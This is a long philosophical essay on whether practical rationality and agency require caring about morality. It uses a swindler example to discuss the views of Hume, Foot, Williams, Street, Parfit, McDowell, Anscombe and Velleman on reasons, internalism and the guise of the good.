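# Whether practical rationality and agency require any orientation to moral goodness

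## What the question asks

Practical rationality is reasoning well about what to do and choosing well, and agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether either one requires an orientation to moral goodness. Some hold that a person who cares nothing for morality must be making a mistake in her reasoning or falling short of acting in the full sense. Others hold that she may be wicked and still reason perfectly well.

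Suppose a swindler spends two years planning a fraud. She keeps exact accounts. She passes up several chances to pocket a small sum early because a missing payment would alert the bank. She needs a partner with a clean name, so she keeps her word to him, even when it costs her money. At the end forty pensioners lose their savings, as she knew they would, and their ruin does not trouble her.

A swindler is plainly a bad person, but that does not settle whether she is also irrational or less than fully an agent. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) illustrates the gap with a knife. The nature of a knife determines what counts as a good one, but that gives nobody a reason to do anything in particular with it. A person may even have conclusive reason to destroy a perfect knife that someone could use to kill. Similarly, the swindler falls below the standard for a good person, but whether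 that standard gives her any reason to change her plans is a separate question.

### What practical rationality may cover

The least disputed part of practical rationality concerns means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The corresponding requirement, the instrumental principle, is to take the necessary means to one's ends or give up the ends. Without the option of giving up the end, a person could create reasons just by adopting ends. A swindler who decided to rob pensioners, for example, would thereby have a reason to forge their signatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, many philosophers find this "bootstrapping" implausible, and a common remedy is to read the principle as a demand for coherence. The swindler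 can meet that demand by forging the signatures or by dropping the fraud, but not by keeping the plan while refusing the forgery it depends on.

Coherence of means and ends is one requirement of structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. Her beliefs should also be consistent, and she should intend to do what she judges she ought to do. If she judges that she ought to go back to work but reads her mystery novel for another hour instead, she shows weakness of will. The swindler meets these requirements well, probably better than most honest people. Followers of David Hume, who think that no end is irrational in itself, mostly accept such requirements, and so do followers of Immanuel Kant, who think that reason binds everyone to the moral law. But Niko Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter, among others, treat coherence as a by-product of responding correctly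 to reasons and deny that it is a requirement in its own right.

A more ambitious theory covers all of an agent's ends at once. On the maximising conception, developed by economists and decision theorists, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values the agent puts on the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the swindler values an honest job at 3, a successful fraud at 10 and prison at −5, and gives the fraud a 70 per cent chance of success. The fraud's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is higher than the job's, so she should commit it. If each of the 40 ruined pensioners counts for −0.2 with her, success is worth only 10 − 8 = 2, the fraud's expected utility drops to −0.1, and she should take the job. The theory constrains the pattern of her preferences (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must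 prefer A to C), but it doesn't favour either valuation of the pensioners.

Prudence is harder to classify. The swindler's patience looks like a rational merit because she gives up money now to satisfy desires she will have later. Derek Parfit asked why, if reason requires her to count the desires she will have at seventy, it does not also require her to count the desires of other people who are seventy now. One can answer that only the agent's own present desires matter, but then someone who knowingly wrecks her old age for a whim today makes no mistake either, and most people think she does.

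Substantive rationality covers the ends themselves. Its more modest part is making vague ends definite enough to look for means to them. People want to succeed in their careers or be loyal to their friends without knowing quite what that involves, and a swindler who wants "security" has to decide what would count as enough. The stronger and more contested idea is that rationality includes responding correctly to reasons, including reasons for having one end rather than another. On this view, a fully coherent agent could still reason badly because she gives no weight to a relevant reason.

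Ignorance is a separate matter, and the swindler cannot claim it as an excuse. In Judith Thomson's example, someone flips the light switch in a dark office and, through a series of unforeseeable coincidences, causes a dangerous flash in the house next door. Flipping the switch was not irrational, even though there was a reason not to do it.

The answer depends a good deal on how far practical rationality extends. *Rationality, instrumental* (Way 2012) observes that if practical rationality is only instrumental, being moral does not always seem to be rational. Some of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". In *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Voorhoeve asked the British moral philosopher Philippa Foot what good it does to call a "cool calculating man" irrational when he cares nothing for morality and never will. She granted that the word might not be exactly right, but thought the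 man was still defective because he fails to recognise and act on something that is a reason. Voorhoeve worried that people say one thing to a man who ignores reasons he himself accepts and quite another to a man who does not see as a reason what they think he should. Reserving "irrational" for the man who ignores reasons he accepts would leave open whether the swindler is missing a reason, and whether missing it is a fault in her reasoning or only in her character.

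### Thin and thick agency

Accounts of agency vary in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in a very general sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception ties action to intention, but some beings that form no intentions still seem to be agents of a kind. Michael Thompson, a student of Foot's, counts even plants among them. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains it, a fern brings about its own growth through cell division, whereas a rubbish heap just gets bigger.

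Thin accounts of agency require little more than goal-directed behaviour. A planning system is anything, living or artificial, that forms plans, fills in the steps and adjusts them to reach a goal. Such a system easily meets this requirement, and the swindler is at least a planning system. Thick accounts require reflective self-government. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, holds that human agents stand at a distance from their impulses and have to choose the principles that determine which impulses give them reasons. But the swindler seems to do a fair amount of this too. She notices the temptation to take the small sum, steps back from it and refuses on principle, though the principle serves theft. Anyone who wants to call her less than fully an agent therefore needs an argument that self-government requires morality.

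Intuition is not much help here, because it is easy to read moral capacities into agency. O'Brien points out in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents people consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that these further features stand out.

The choice of account also affects what an argument from agency could prove. If agency is only the capacity to act for reasons, nearly everyone who deliberates has it and cannot easily opt out, but it is hard to see how any particular moral rule would follow. A richer account provides more premises for deriving moral rules, but the International Encyclopedia of Ethics notes that someone can then ask why she should be an agent of that richer kind.

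### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Kant's distinction between two sorts of "ought" lets us state the dispute about reasons more exactly. A hypothetical imperative gives an agent reason to act only if she has a certain end. Whether someone ought to buy a plane ticket to New York today normally depends on whether she means to go there, and if she gives up the trip, nobody has grounds to tell her to buy the ticket. A categorical imperative gives an agent reason to act whatever her ends. Moral requirements are the usual candidates. Adults tell a child who wants to escape punishment not to lie, even when the lie would succeed, and they do not withdraw the instruction if they learn that the child does not care about honesty.

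An instruction can be hypothetical even if its wording doesn't show it, as "Buy the ticket today" is despite having no "if" in it. The dispute is about whether the wrongness of the swindler's conduct gives her, with the ends she has, a reason to stop. Someone can doubt that it does and still accept that moral rules apply to her, making her conduct wrong whatever she happens to want.

A sceptic may not be able to avoid the problem by accepting only hypothetical imperatives, because the instrumental principle itself seems to bind people whether or not they want to comply with it. A person who wills an end, refuses the only means to it and says she does not care about coherence is still open to criticism. Jean Hampton used this point to argue that anyone who rejects objective norms in general must explain why they accept this one.

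### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who understands moral claims but is unmoved by them. An example is a swindler who readily agrees that it is wrong to rob pensioners and keeps robbing them. She differs from a weak-willed thief, who has some motivation to be honest but gives in to greed. She also differs from a severely depressed person, who may have lost motivation in general, because her motivation to pursue her other aims is intact.

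Moral judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act morally required necessarily brings some motivation to do it, though the motivation may be slight and other desires may outweigh it. Externalists think the link is contingent, however common. As Bromwich (2013) notes, they cite everyday amoralism as evidence that a person can sincerely make the judgement and feel no motivation at all.

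Michael Smith's main argument for internalism starts from how motivation follows changes in moral judgement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a woman who pickets an abortion clinic comes to accept that abortion is permissible, and everyone expects her to stop picketing. Internalists say that the nature of moral judgement explains this. Externalists such as Sigrun Svavarsdottir answer that an ordinary desire to be moral explains it just as well, and that some people lack this desire. Internalists usually reply to the case of the swindler that she does not sincerely judge the fraud wrong. They say she uses "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, like a criminal who remorsefully tells the judge that what he did was "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence.

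That reply fits some cases better than others. After twenty years of acting on her belief that she ought to help the sick and poor, an aid worker may decide that she has done enough and lose all motivation to help, while still holding the belief. She does not seem insincere or confused about the meaning of "ought". Partly because of such cases, many internalists have adopted weaker versions of their view. Smith's version connects judgement with motivation only in people who are practically rational, so an amoralist is possible but irrational. Adina Roskies objects that this version risks becoming trivial. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the amoralist is irrational by definition, and calling her irrational adds no information about her.

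If the strong form of internalism is true, the swindler either has some faint motive to spare the pensioners or does not really judge that she ought to. Even then, it would not follow that she reasons badly. She might have no moral opinions at all and plan just as well.

### Four claims

People who say that rationality or agency requires an orientation to goodness may have any of four claims in mind.

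According to the aim claim, anyone who acts intentionally pursues something they see as good in some way. Thomas Aquinas held a version of it, Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in the twentieth century, and Foot, in her later work, came close when she wrote that "human beings go for what they see as good". The swindler fits the claim because she sees the money, or the comfort it will buy, as good. The aim claim could be true of everyone even if agents had reason to do only what served their own desires. The pensioners' ruin would then give the swindler no reason to stop, and she would make no rational mistake in disregarding it.

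The reasons claim is that an agent who ignores moral reasons is to that extent practically irrational. Foot defended it at the end of her career, after years of arguing against it. It could be true even if the swindler's own will contains no hidden moral commitment. Perhaps the pensioners' ruin simply counts against the fraud, much as smoke counts in favour of believing that there is a fire. The swindler would then be reasoning badly if she gave it no weight, even if she contradicted none of her own plans or principles.

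Korsgaard thinks the search would find something. She is the best-known defender of the commitment claim, that anyone who acts is already committed to moral requirements, whether or not they know it. If she is right, the swindler's mistake is a kind of inconsistency, and Korsgaard means this to support the reasons claim as well. The swindler may still never notice the inconsistency. Anyone who accepts Euclid's axioms is committed to Pythagoras' theorem, yet plenty of people who accept them get better at reasoning for decades without proving it. Even if the swindler did notice, she might be too weak-willed to act on it.

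The prediction claim is that agents that reason better will in fact come to act more morally. Peter Singer gave a version of it for human beings in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people towards impartial concern further than they meant to go. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, makes it harder to extend the claim to all possible agents, including artificial planners. The prediction claim could be true even if the other three are false. Suppose clever traders work out that cheating loses customers, and become honest for that reason alone. Better reasoning would have improved their conduct, even though profit was their only reason to be honest.

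Evidence therefore bears on the four claims in different ways. A survey of how people behave as their reasoning improves would test the prediction claim directly. It could not by itself show that the swindler has a reason to spare the pensioners, and her failure to reform would not show that she lacks one.

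## The view that morality is rationally optional

The argument that the swindler reasons perfectly well goes back to David Hume, who claimed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning alone cannot give anyone an end. On his account, reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what. A merchant can add up what he owes, but the total moves him to act only because he wants to pay his debts or stay out of court. Similarly, learning that a powder cures fever moves only someone who wants a cure.

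Hume also argued that desires cannot conflict with reason, because they cannot be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire, he thought, represents nothing. Someone who is angry is just in that state, much as he is thirsty or five feet tall. People do call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a factual mistake or when the person chooses means that will not work, but in both cases the error is in a belief. Someone can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without making any such error.

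Hume added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater good. On this view, the swindler makes no error of reason in ruining the pensioners or in knowingly ruining herself. Most of Hume's followers do not go this far and add requirements of coherence. Korsgaard argues, however, that those who deny reason any authority over ends are not entitled to the instrumental principle, which requires taking the means to one's ends.

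The argument also has a gap. Intentions are neither true nor false, yet it is irrational to intend to be in both Leeds and London at noon. So even if desires cannot be false, they might still be irrational in some other way. Hume's followers need a further argument to show that they never are.

### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Before Foot adopted her version of this view, she argued in the late 1950s that everyone has reason to be just, whatever they want, because the virtues serve a person much as healthy limbs do. People pursue nearly all their aims among others who can help or hinder them, so they need the trust that justice brings. This argument has difficulty with the person whom justice will ruin, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "tight corner". Foot first replied that one should assess the general disposition to be just, not each just act by itself, but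 she later cited the tight corner as a reason for changing her mind. The swindler illustrates the problem, since she is scrupulous with the partner she needs but robs pensioners whose help she can do without.

The new position appeared in 1972 in Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, which starts from the contrast behind Kant's distinction between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. People withdraw advice about a plane ticket once the trip is off, but they don't withdraw "You should not rob pensioners" when they learn that the swindler doesn't care about the victims. Kantians treat this as a sign that moral judgements are categorical imperatives.

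People also use "should" unconditionally about etiquette. A guest should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. Suppose a club bars women from its smoking room, and the secretary tells a member not to bring any in. The secretary does not take this back on learning that the man will resign the next day. Yet few people think that a guest who does not care about etiquette has any reason to reply in the third person. So the unconditional wording of a rule, including a moral rule, cannot show that everyone has a reason to follow it.

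Kantians therefore have to find something that morality has and etiquette lacks. Foot considered several candidates, including the charge that the amoralist is inconsistent, and replied that such a person "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He hasn't broken a rule he accepted, because he never accepted it. Foot also saw no inconsistency in his doing to others what he would hate them to do to him, and a swindler can hate the thought of being robbed and still rob.

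Foot also found little behind the idea that people simply *have to* do what is right. A man has to go along when stronger men drag him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has taken on the job. Moral requirements are different because they are supposed to hold without force or penalty, and whether or not anyone has agreed to them. Foot suspected that the talk of necessity reflects a feeling left behind by strict moral teaching. People can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downwards, and perhaps they can likewise feel bound without being bound in any special way.

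D. Z. Phillips objects that people can leave a club or give up polite society but cannot resign from morality, an objection Bakhurst (2022) takes up in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. Morality does differ from clubs in this way, but it less clearly differs from etiquette, because someone who drops out of polite society still counts as rude when he insults his host. If nobody can escape moral assessment, then the swindler is wicked whatever she wants, which Foot had already granted. That leaves open whether the wickedness of her plan gives her a reason to drop it.

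The etiquette comparison rebuts a bad argument for the authority of morality. It does less to show that morality has no such authority, since two sets of rules can be worded in the same way but have different reasons behind them. To reach the stronger conclusion, Foot also relied on an account of irrationality. She wrote that irrational actions are those in which a person defeats his own purposes, either by frustrating his ends or by doing what is likely to be bad for him. She gave little argument for this account, and it is the part of her argument that Warren Quinn later persuaded her to give up.

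Readers often miss that Foot did not think all reasons depend on what a person happens to want. She held that everyone has reason to look after their own interests and that someone who does not care about them is irrational. On Foot's view, a swindler whose fraud would put her in prison for twenty years would therefore be irrational even if she didn't mind the prospect.

This makes the position more moderate than Hume's, but also less stable. Foot followed Kant in classing advice about self-interest as hypothetical. Kant could justify this because he believed that everybody necessarily wants to be happy. But if self-interest gives reasons even to people who don't care about it, such advice fits the definition of a categorical imperative, and Parfit's question about other people's old age applies again. Foot later raised this objection to her own earlier view. In a 2002 interview with Voorhoeve,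 she described a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. She thought it very hard to find a basis for calling him irrational that wouldn't also apply to people indifferent to justice or charity. By then she called her 1972 view of reasons "brash".

### Morality without a duty to care

Many philosophers have thought that Foot's view would destroy morality, since a person who acts well only because of some desire seems not to be acting morally. Foot agreed that someone who gives alms to win praise is not charitable. But she thought Kant was wrong to assume that anyone who does not act from duty is after their own pleasure or happiness. People can simply want others to be better off. Someone with that desire cares about the end that charity serves and has no ulterior motive.

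Justice is a harder case because, unlike charity, it has no single end. A just act can leave people worse off, as when it means returning money to a rich man who will waste it. Foot suggested that a just person may love truth and liberty and want everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. Similarly, an honest person may want to live openly with her neighbours, so that a lie bothers her even when it will do no harm. People actually have these ends, and some make great sacrifices for them.

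Foot accepted that someone who lacks these ends still ought, morally speaking, to care. She denied that this gives him any reason to start caring, and said that people who think otherwise are trying to give the word "ought" a "magic force". For those who may find this alarming, she pointed to the citizens of besieged Leningrad, who relied on one another's devotion to the city and were not troubled by the thought that it was contingent. Perhaps moral people could also see themselves as volunteers. Krishna, in *Volunteers and Conscripts*, asks whether a system this contingent would still deserve to be called morality. Its content would at least be much the same, because Foot still thought that facts about human life determine what counts as just or cruel. She compared morality with etiquette only in the reasons it gives, and did not think that moral rules were mere conventions.

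The drawback of this view is that people who choose to be moral cannot give a swindler an argument that she would be irrational to reject. They can appeal to her interests, try to get her to care, or stop her.

### Williams on reasons and motives

Foot mostly assumed an account of irrationality, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued for one. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he distinguished two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is false unless the act would serve one of the person's motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are.

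On the simplest internal theory, people have a reason to do whatever satisfies their desires. Williams thought this too simple. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire and his belief explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, and given the belief he is acting rationally. But it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, since he only thinks he has one. People can also have reasons they do not know about, as this man has a reason to put the glass down.

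In a later formulation of his view, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from her existing motives. He understood both deliberation and motives broadly. Deliberation includes finding means to an end, fitting several aims together, deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to start or stop wanting it. Motives include loyalties, emotional habits and commitments to projects, and many of them are not selfish.

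This generosity matters for the swindler, who sees the pensioners as forty lines in a ledger. If she imagined a pensioner opening the letter from the bank, she might be unable to go through with the fraud, perhaps because the woman reminded her of her grandmother. In that case she may well have had an internal reason all along to drop it. Or she might imagine the scene in full and feel nothing. Williams accepted that there is no sharp line between reasoning and conversion, so in some cases it will be indeterminate whether she has such a reason.

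Williams went further than Foot on self-interest. He held that if someone has no interest in the medicine he needs, and neither better information nor deliberation would change this, then he has no reason, in the internal sense, to take it. Williams added that people are rarely in a position to know this about anyone, and that when they say such a man has a reason to take his medicine, they usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

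Bernard Williams's argument against external reasons uses the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams asks whether he could still have a reason to do so.

Williams began with the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. The truth of the family's claim could not by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since the claim was supposedly true even while he had no wish to enlist. His coming to believe the claim might explain it. But if Owen really believed that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would already be motivated by it, and the reason would now be internal. So the family must hold that Owen could acquire the belief,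 and the new motive with it, by deliberating correctly and not just by being carried away by a stirring speech. Williams asked what Owen could deliberate *from*. If he starts from motives he already has, the reason was internal to begin with, and without such motives the deliberation seems to have no starting point.

Williams concluded that external claims about reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He called it "bluff" to accuse someone of irrationality on the basis of such a claim. It may still be sensible to call a person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. Queloz (2025), in *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance*, reads this theory of reasons as the philosophical underpinning of Williams's liberalism. Owen's case suggests why the two might be connected, since his family present what is only their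 own wish as a requirement of reason.

The argument is strong against the Wingraves, partly because hardly anyone now thinks that family tradition gives Owen a reason. It is weaker as a general proof because it depends on the premise that deliberation can produce a new motive only by starting from an old one. Someone who thinks that a person can be moved simply by recognising that an act would cause terrible suffering will reject that premise.

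### The coherent Caligula

The swindler may have some sympathy left for imagination to work on, so a case described by the philosopher Allan Gibbard is a harder test of this view. Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer, an example Sharon Street has discussed at length. This Caligula has no false beliefs, and he has thought his values through and found no conflict among them. He wants the suffering for its own sake, not as a way to get admiration or revenge.

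According to Hume and Williams, this Caligula makes no mistake in his reasoning when he tortures someone, and the victim's agony gives him no reason to stop. Many people find this impossible to believe. They think the agony does give him a reason to stop, and that a theory that denies this has left something out.

Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own evaluative standpoint, and she accepts that a coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop being cruel. Part of her defence is that this Caligula is very unlike the real one. Actual cruel people tend to be muddled and frightened. They usually care about things that their cruelty damages, and they often have false beliefs about their victims, so much of our confidence that they are making a mistake may come from mistakes they really do make. Even if the coherent Caligula has no reason to stop, everyone else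 can have excellent reasons to lock him up.

I do not think this removes the disagreement. Caligula needs to understand well what suffering is like in order to cause as much of it as he can, so his defenders can reasonably ask what he fails to grasp. His critics can answer that he fails to grasp that suffering is a reason against causing it, and that no amount of psychological detail amounts to grasping that. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis bears on the further question of whether any such mind could exist.

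### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Moral horror may distort our judgement of Caligula. Derek Parfit's best-known case against Hume avoids this, because only the agent gets hurt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care in advance about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, though he doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that Tuesdays are special in some other way.

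This man's preferences can be consistent, but they seem irrational. If they are irrational, then Hume was wrong, because what people care about can be irrational even when they have all their facts right.

Street replied that the case changes when one fills in the details. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes the two versions Street distinguished. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. Once Tuesday arrives, he cares about the pain like anyone else and tries to undo what he arranged on Monday. He is less like one person with an odd preference than a series of people at war with each other. In the second version, he stays indifferent on Tuesday. He feels the pain but regards it calmly, somewhat as a Buddhist monk might regard the heat of burning coals. Street thinks such a man would be a very strange, alien creature, but not obviously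 irrational.

Chappell objected that the detached man is sensibly choosing to have his pains on the days when they will not make him suffer. To test the original idea, we need a man who suffers in the same way every day but is indifferent to Tuesday's suffering because it is Tuesday's. Suppose he can choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when experimenters will convince him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

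This seems to me a good objection to the reply as Chappell reports it. Street could still insist that a man who chose Tuesday would be only more alien, not irrational, but she could no longer explain away his apparent irrationality by saying that he does not really suffer. That leaves a strong intuition that he is irrational, which people who already accept Hume's view may be prepared to give up.

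Even if Parfit is right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, showing that the swindler is irrational requires further argument. The man in Parfit's example distinguishes between his own pains solely by the day on which they occur, whereas the swindler distinguishes between herself and other people. Her distinction may turn out to be just as arbitrary, but it does not seem arbitrary in the same way, because she will live through her own old age and never through theirs. The Tuesday case is evidence that rationality involves more than coherence, but not that it involves concern for strangers.

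### McDowell's reply to Foot

John McDowell answered Foot in 1978 by rejecting the idea, common among Hume's followers, that a belief about the facts can never move anyone without a separate desire. He did not appeal to a law of pure reason. Suppose I notice that my remark has embarrassed someone, and I apologise. A Humean would say that I learn a neutral fact and also happen to want not to embarrass people. On McDowell's view, as Bakhurst sets it out, I see the embarrassment as calling for an apology, and seeing it that way can be enough to move me. One can still say that I wanted to apologise, but I wanted to because I saw a reason to.

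If this is right, a kind person and a callous person conceive of the situation differently, rather than agreeing on all the facts and differing only in their feelings about them. An honest clerk who came across the swindler's ledger would see forty people about to lose their savings, and see that as a reason to go to the police. The swindler could recite the same figures without seeing them that way.

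McDowell also thought that in serious cases a virtuous person does not weigh the moral reason against the others. A judge who knows that the accused is innocent gives no weight to the convenience of convicting him, because his innocence "silences" it. Some critics find this psychologically unrealistic. *Virtuous Construal* defends a narrower version of the idea, on which virtuous people need not be detached or unfeeling. But silencing is an account of how virtuous people think, so it does not describe the swindler's thinking.

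McDowell's reply seriously weakens one step in Foot's argument. If the right view of a situation can supply a reason without a prior desire, then someone's lack of desire to act well doesn't show that she has no reason to. The pensioners' ruin could be a reason to stop that the swindler fails to see.

I think it also shows that she is irrational, but only if "irrational" applies to anyone who misses a reason. In Bakhurst's example, Harry is about to lay off an employee, Anthony, and Sukaina tells him that it would be wrong because of the harm to Anthony. If Harry is unmoved, she can mention Anthony's dependants or how hard it will be for him to find another job. This may work if Harry has forgotten something or failed to imagine it. But suppose he knows all of it and still doesn't see it as a reason. Some Kantians say that Sukaina's reason is therefore incomplete and needs the support of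 a general principle of practical reason. Bakhurst replies that ordinary moral reasons are sufficient as they are, and that there is no prospect of deriving them from a supreme principle of morality or from other standards of rationality.

He may be right, but if so, Sukaina can cite no principle that Harry must contradict by ignoring her. Harry's failure looks more like insensitivity than a mistake in reasoning. McDowell seems to have been content with this. In a later reply to Williams, *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), he suggested that a person whose upbringing had left him blind to such reasons might need something like a conversion to see them, and he did not insist on calling that person irrational.

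### The verdict on the swindler

Foot in 1972 and Williams would both deny that the swindler is irrational, though on different conditions. Foot would deny it if the fraud is not bad for her, and Williams if nothing she already cares about would lead her, after clear thought, to give it up. If the fraud pays, and she can picture the pensioners' ruin without being moved, she is wicked but reasons well.

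I think the swindler need not be contradicting herself or defeating her own purposes, unless Korsgaard or someone else can find a hidden commitment in her will. The claim that the pensioners' ruin gives her no reason to stop is less secure. Foot based it on an account of irrationality that she later abandoned, and Williams on a premise about deliberation that McDowell gives some grounds to doubt. The swindler could have a reason to spare the pensioners and fail to see it. Whether that failure would be a fault in her reasoning depends on whether reasoning well includes caring about the right things, and neither the comparison with etiquette nor the example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can settle that.

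## The view that every agent pursues something as good, though not always as morally good

According to the aim claim, traditionally called the guise of the good, people can want only what they see as good in some way. The traditional name goes back to medieval philosophers such as Aquinas, who taught that people desire whatever they desire *sub specie boni*, under the appearance of the good. Hume, by contrast, thought that people could want anything without making a mistake of reason.

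What appears good to an agent may not be good. Orsi (2015), in *The Guise of the Good*, describes getting up from his desk to put drops in his tired eyes. He might pick up an irritating saline solution by accident, or he might only want to please his doctor. Either way, the action has a point from his perspective, and we can't explain why he did it without mentioning that point.

According to Willows (2022), Aquinas and Aristotle both meant the doctrine mainly as a metaphysical claim, based on the idea that goodness and actuality are equivalent. Aquinas did not rest it on examples like this. Modern defenders mostly argue from what it takes to understand someone's wanting or doing something.

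### The saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, says he just wants it. His listeners will try to find out what seems desirable to him about the mud. If he replies that anything can be an object of desire and that this happens to be his, Anscombe thinks he is talking "fair nonsense". He could make himself understood by saying that he wants to pot a seedling, or that the smell reminds him of a river he swam in as a boy. This need not be a good enough reason to fetch mud, but without something of the kind nobody can understand what his wanting it amounts to.

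Anscombe held more generally that a person acts intentionally when the question "Why?", asked to find out her reason, applies to what she does. Asked why she is forging a signature, the swindler might say that she wants to get into an account so that she can move the money and live by the sea. Asked why she wants to live by the sea, she might say that it is pleasant there. Anscombe called an answer like this last one a desirability characterisation, and Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains that it is meant to make any further "Why?" pointless or impossible.

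Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes Anscombe as saying that the good the agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". A man may wrongly believe that mud cures eczema, but the health he hopes to get from it really is good. Many later defenders of the view require only that the aim be good by the agent's own idea of the good.

Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and that nobody can "believe a saucer of mud" either, so part of the oddity of wanting one may be grammatical. One can fix the example by supposing that someone wants to carry a saucer of mud around all day. That still sounds mad, but an opponent can insist that it is a coherent thing to want.

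### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example, from *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), avoids the problem about grammar. A man has an odd disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn was arguing against philosophers who think that a desire is basically a disposition to act and that having one can give a person a reason to act on it. The man's disposition may be as strong as anyone's desire for food, yet it seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio. Quinn's explanation was that the man sees nothing good in having the radios on. Ordinary desires, on this view, make sense of what people do because people see something good in what they want.

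Quinn's argument is more convincing about reasons than about action. The man can hunt for the switch, check the plug and wait until his host has left the room, and all of that looks intentional. He has a goal and plans how to reach it, as a machine might even if it saw nothing as good. So someone can agree with Quinn that a bare disposition gives nobody a reason, and still deny that all intentional action aims at something the agent sees as good.

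### Wanting what is bad

Michael Stocker began the modern attack on the doctrine in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He thought philosophers had tied wanting too closely to valuing and had forgotten about mood, energy and care. A depressed woman may know that a walk would do her good and have no wish to go. Other people want to do something because it is harmful.

Depression counts against the converse of the aim claim, that people want whatever they judge to be good, but one can hold the aim claim without its converse. The wish to do harm is a more serious problem. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, considers someone who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt, and who may admit that this makes the remark thoroughly bad. Augustine wrote of stealing pears as a boy with no motive except wickedness itself. Most scholars since Aquinas have read him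 as then finding some apparent good behind the theft, but Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine’s Pear Theft*, notes that Augustine offers two such explanations, which seem to exclude each other. One can usually think of some good that a person might have been after, which is a reason to be wary of the goods that defenders of the aim claim supply afterwards.

David Velleman's *The Guise of the Good* (1992) attacked the account of desire behind the view that every agent pursues something as good. Suppose a cook wants his stew to taste better, believes that sage will improve it, and adds sage. Donald Davidson presented this as a piece of reasoning in which the desire supplies a premise such as "It is desirable to improve the taste". Velleman objected that small children want things long before they have any idea of what is desirable. A defender can reply that wanting something is regarding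 it as good, and that this requires no separate thought about goodness, just as believing that it is raining is regarding that as true without a separate thought about truth.

Velleman answers that regarding something as true is not enough for belief. People who fantasise about winning the lottery also regard it as true, in imagination. Belief differs because it aims at regarding as true only what really is true, and so it responds to evidence. To parallel belief, desire would have to aim at regarding as good only what really is good, and Velleman sees no sign that it does. He thinks desiring differs from wishing because people desire only what they think they might attain. Someone can wish, but not desire, that she had been born a century earlier. Desire aims at the attainable, and many attainable things are worthless or bad.

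Velleman uses perversity to test the view that desire aims at the good. Nobody can believe that she is five inches taller than she is, because she can see that this is false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, it would be equally impossible to want something under the description "a bad thing to do", yet people seem to do so. Milton's Satan, for example, cries "Evil be thou my Good" in *Paradise Lost*. Anscombe had suggested that Satan might condemn goodness as slavish and inglorious, in which case the good he sees in evil is the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objects that this produces "a rather sappy Satan", who wants liberty and glory like everyone else and merely considers virtue an obstacle to them.

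In his other case, which is closer to ordinary life, a man in despair after a terrible disappointment smashes some crockery. He does it because it is utterly worthless, and in his despair that makes sense to him. If smashing things seemed good, even for someone in his state, he would deliberately not do it. He isn't trying to feel better either, since that also strikes him as absurd. Velleman concludes that someone who acts for a reason need not care about what is good but must care about what makes sense, an idea he later developed into a theory of agency.

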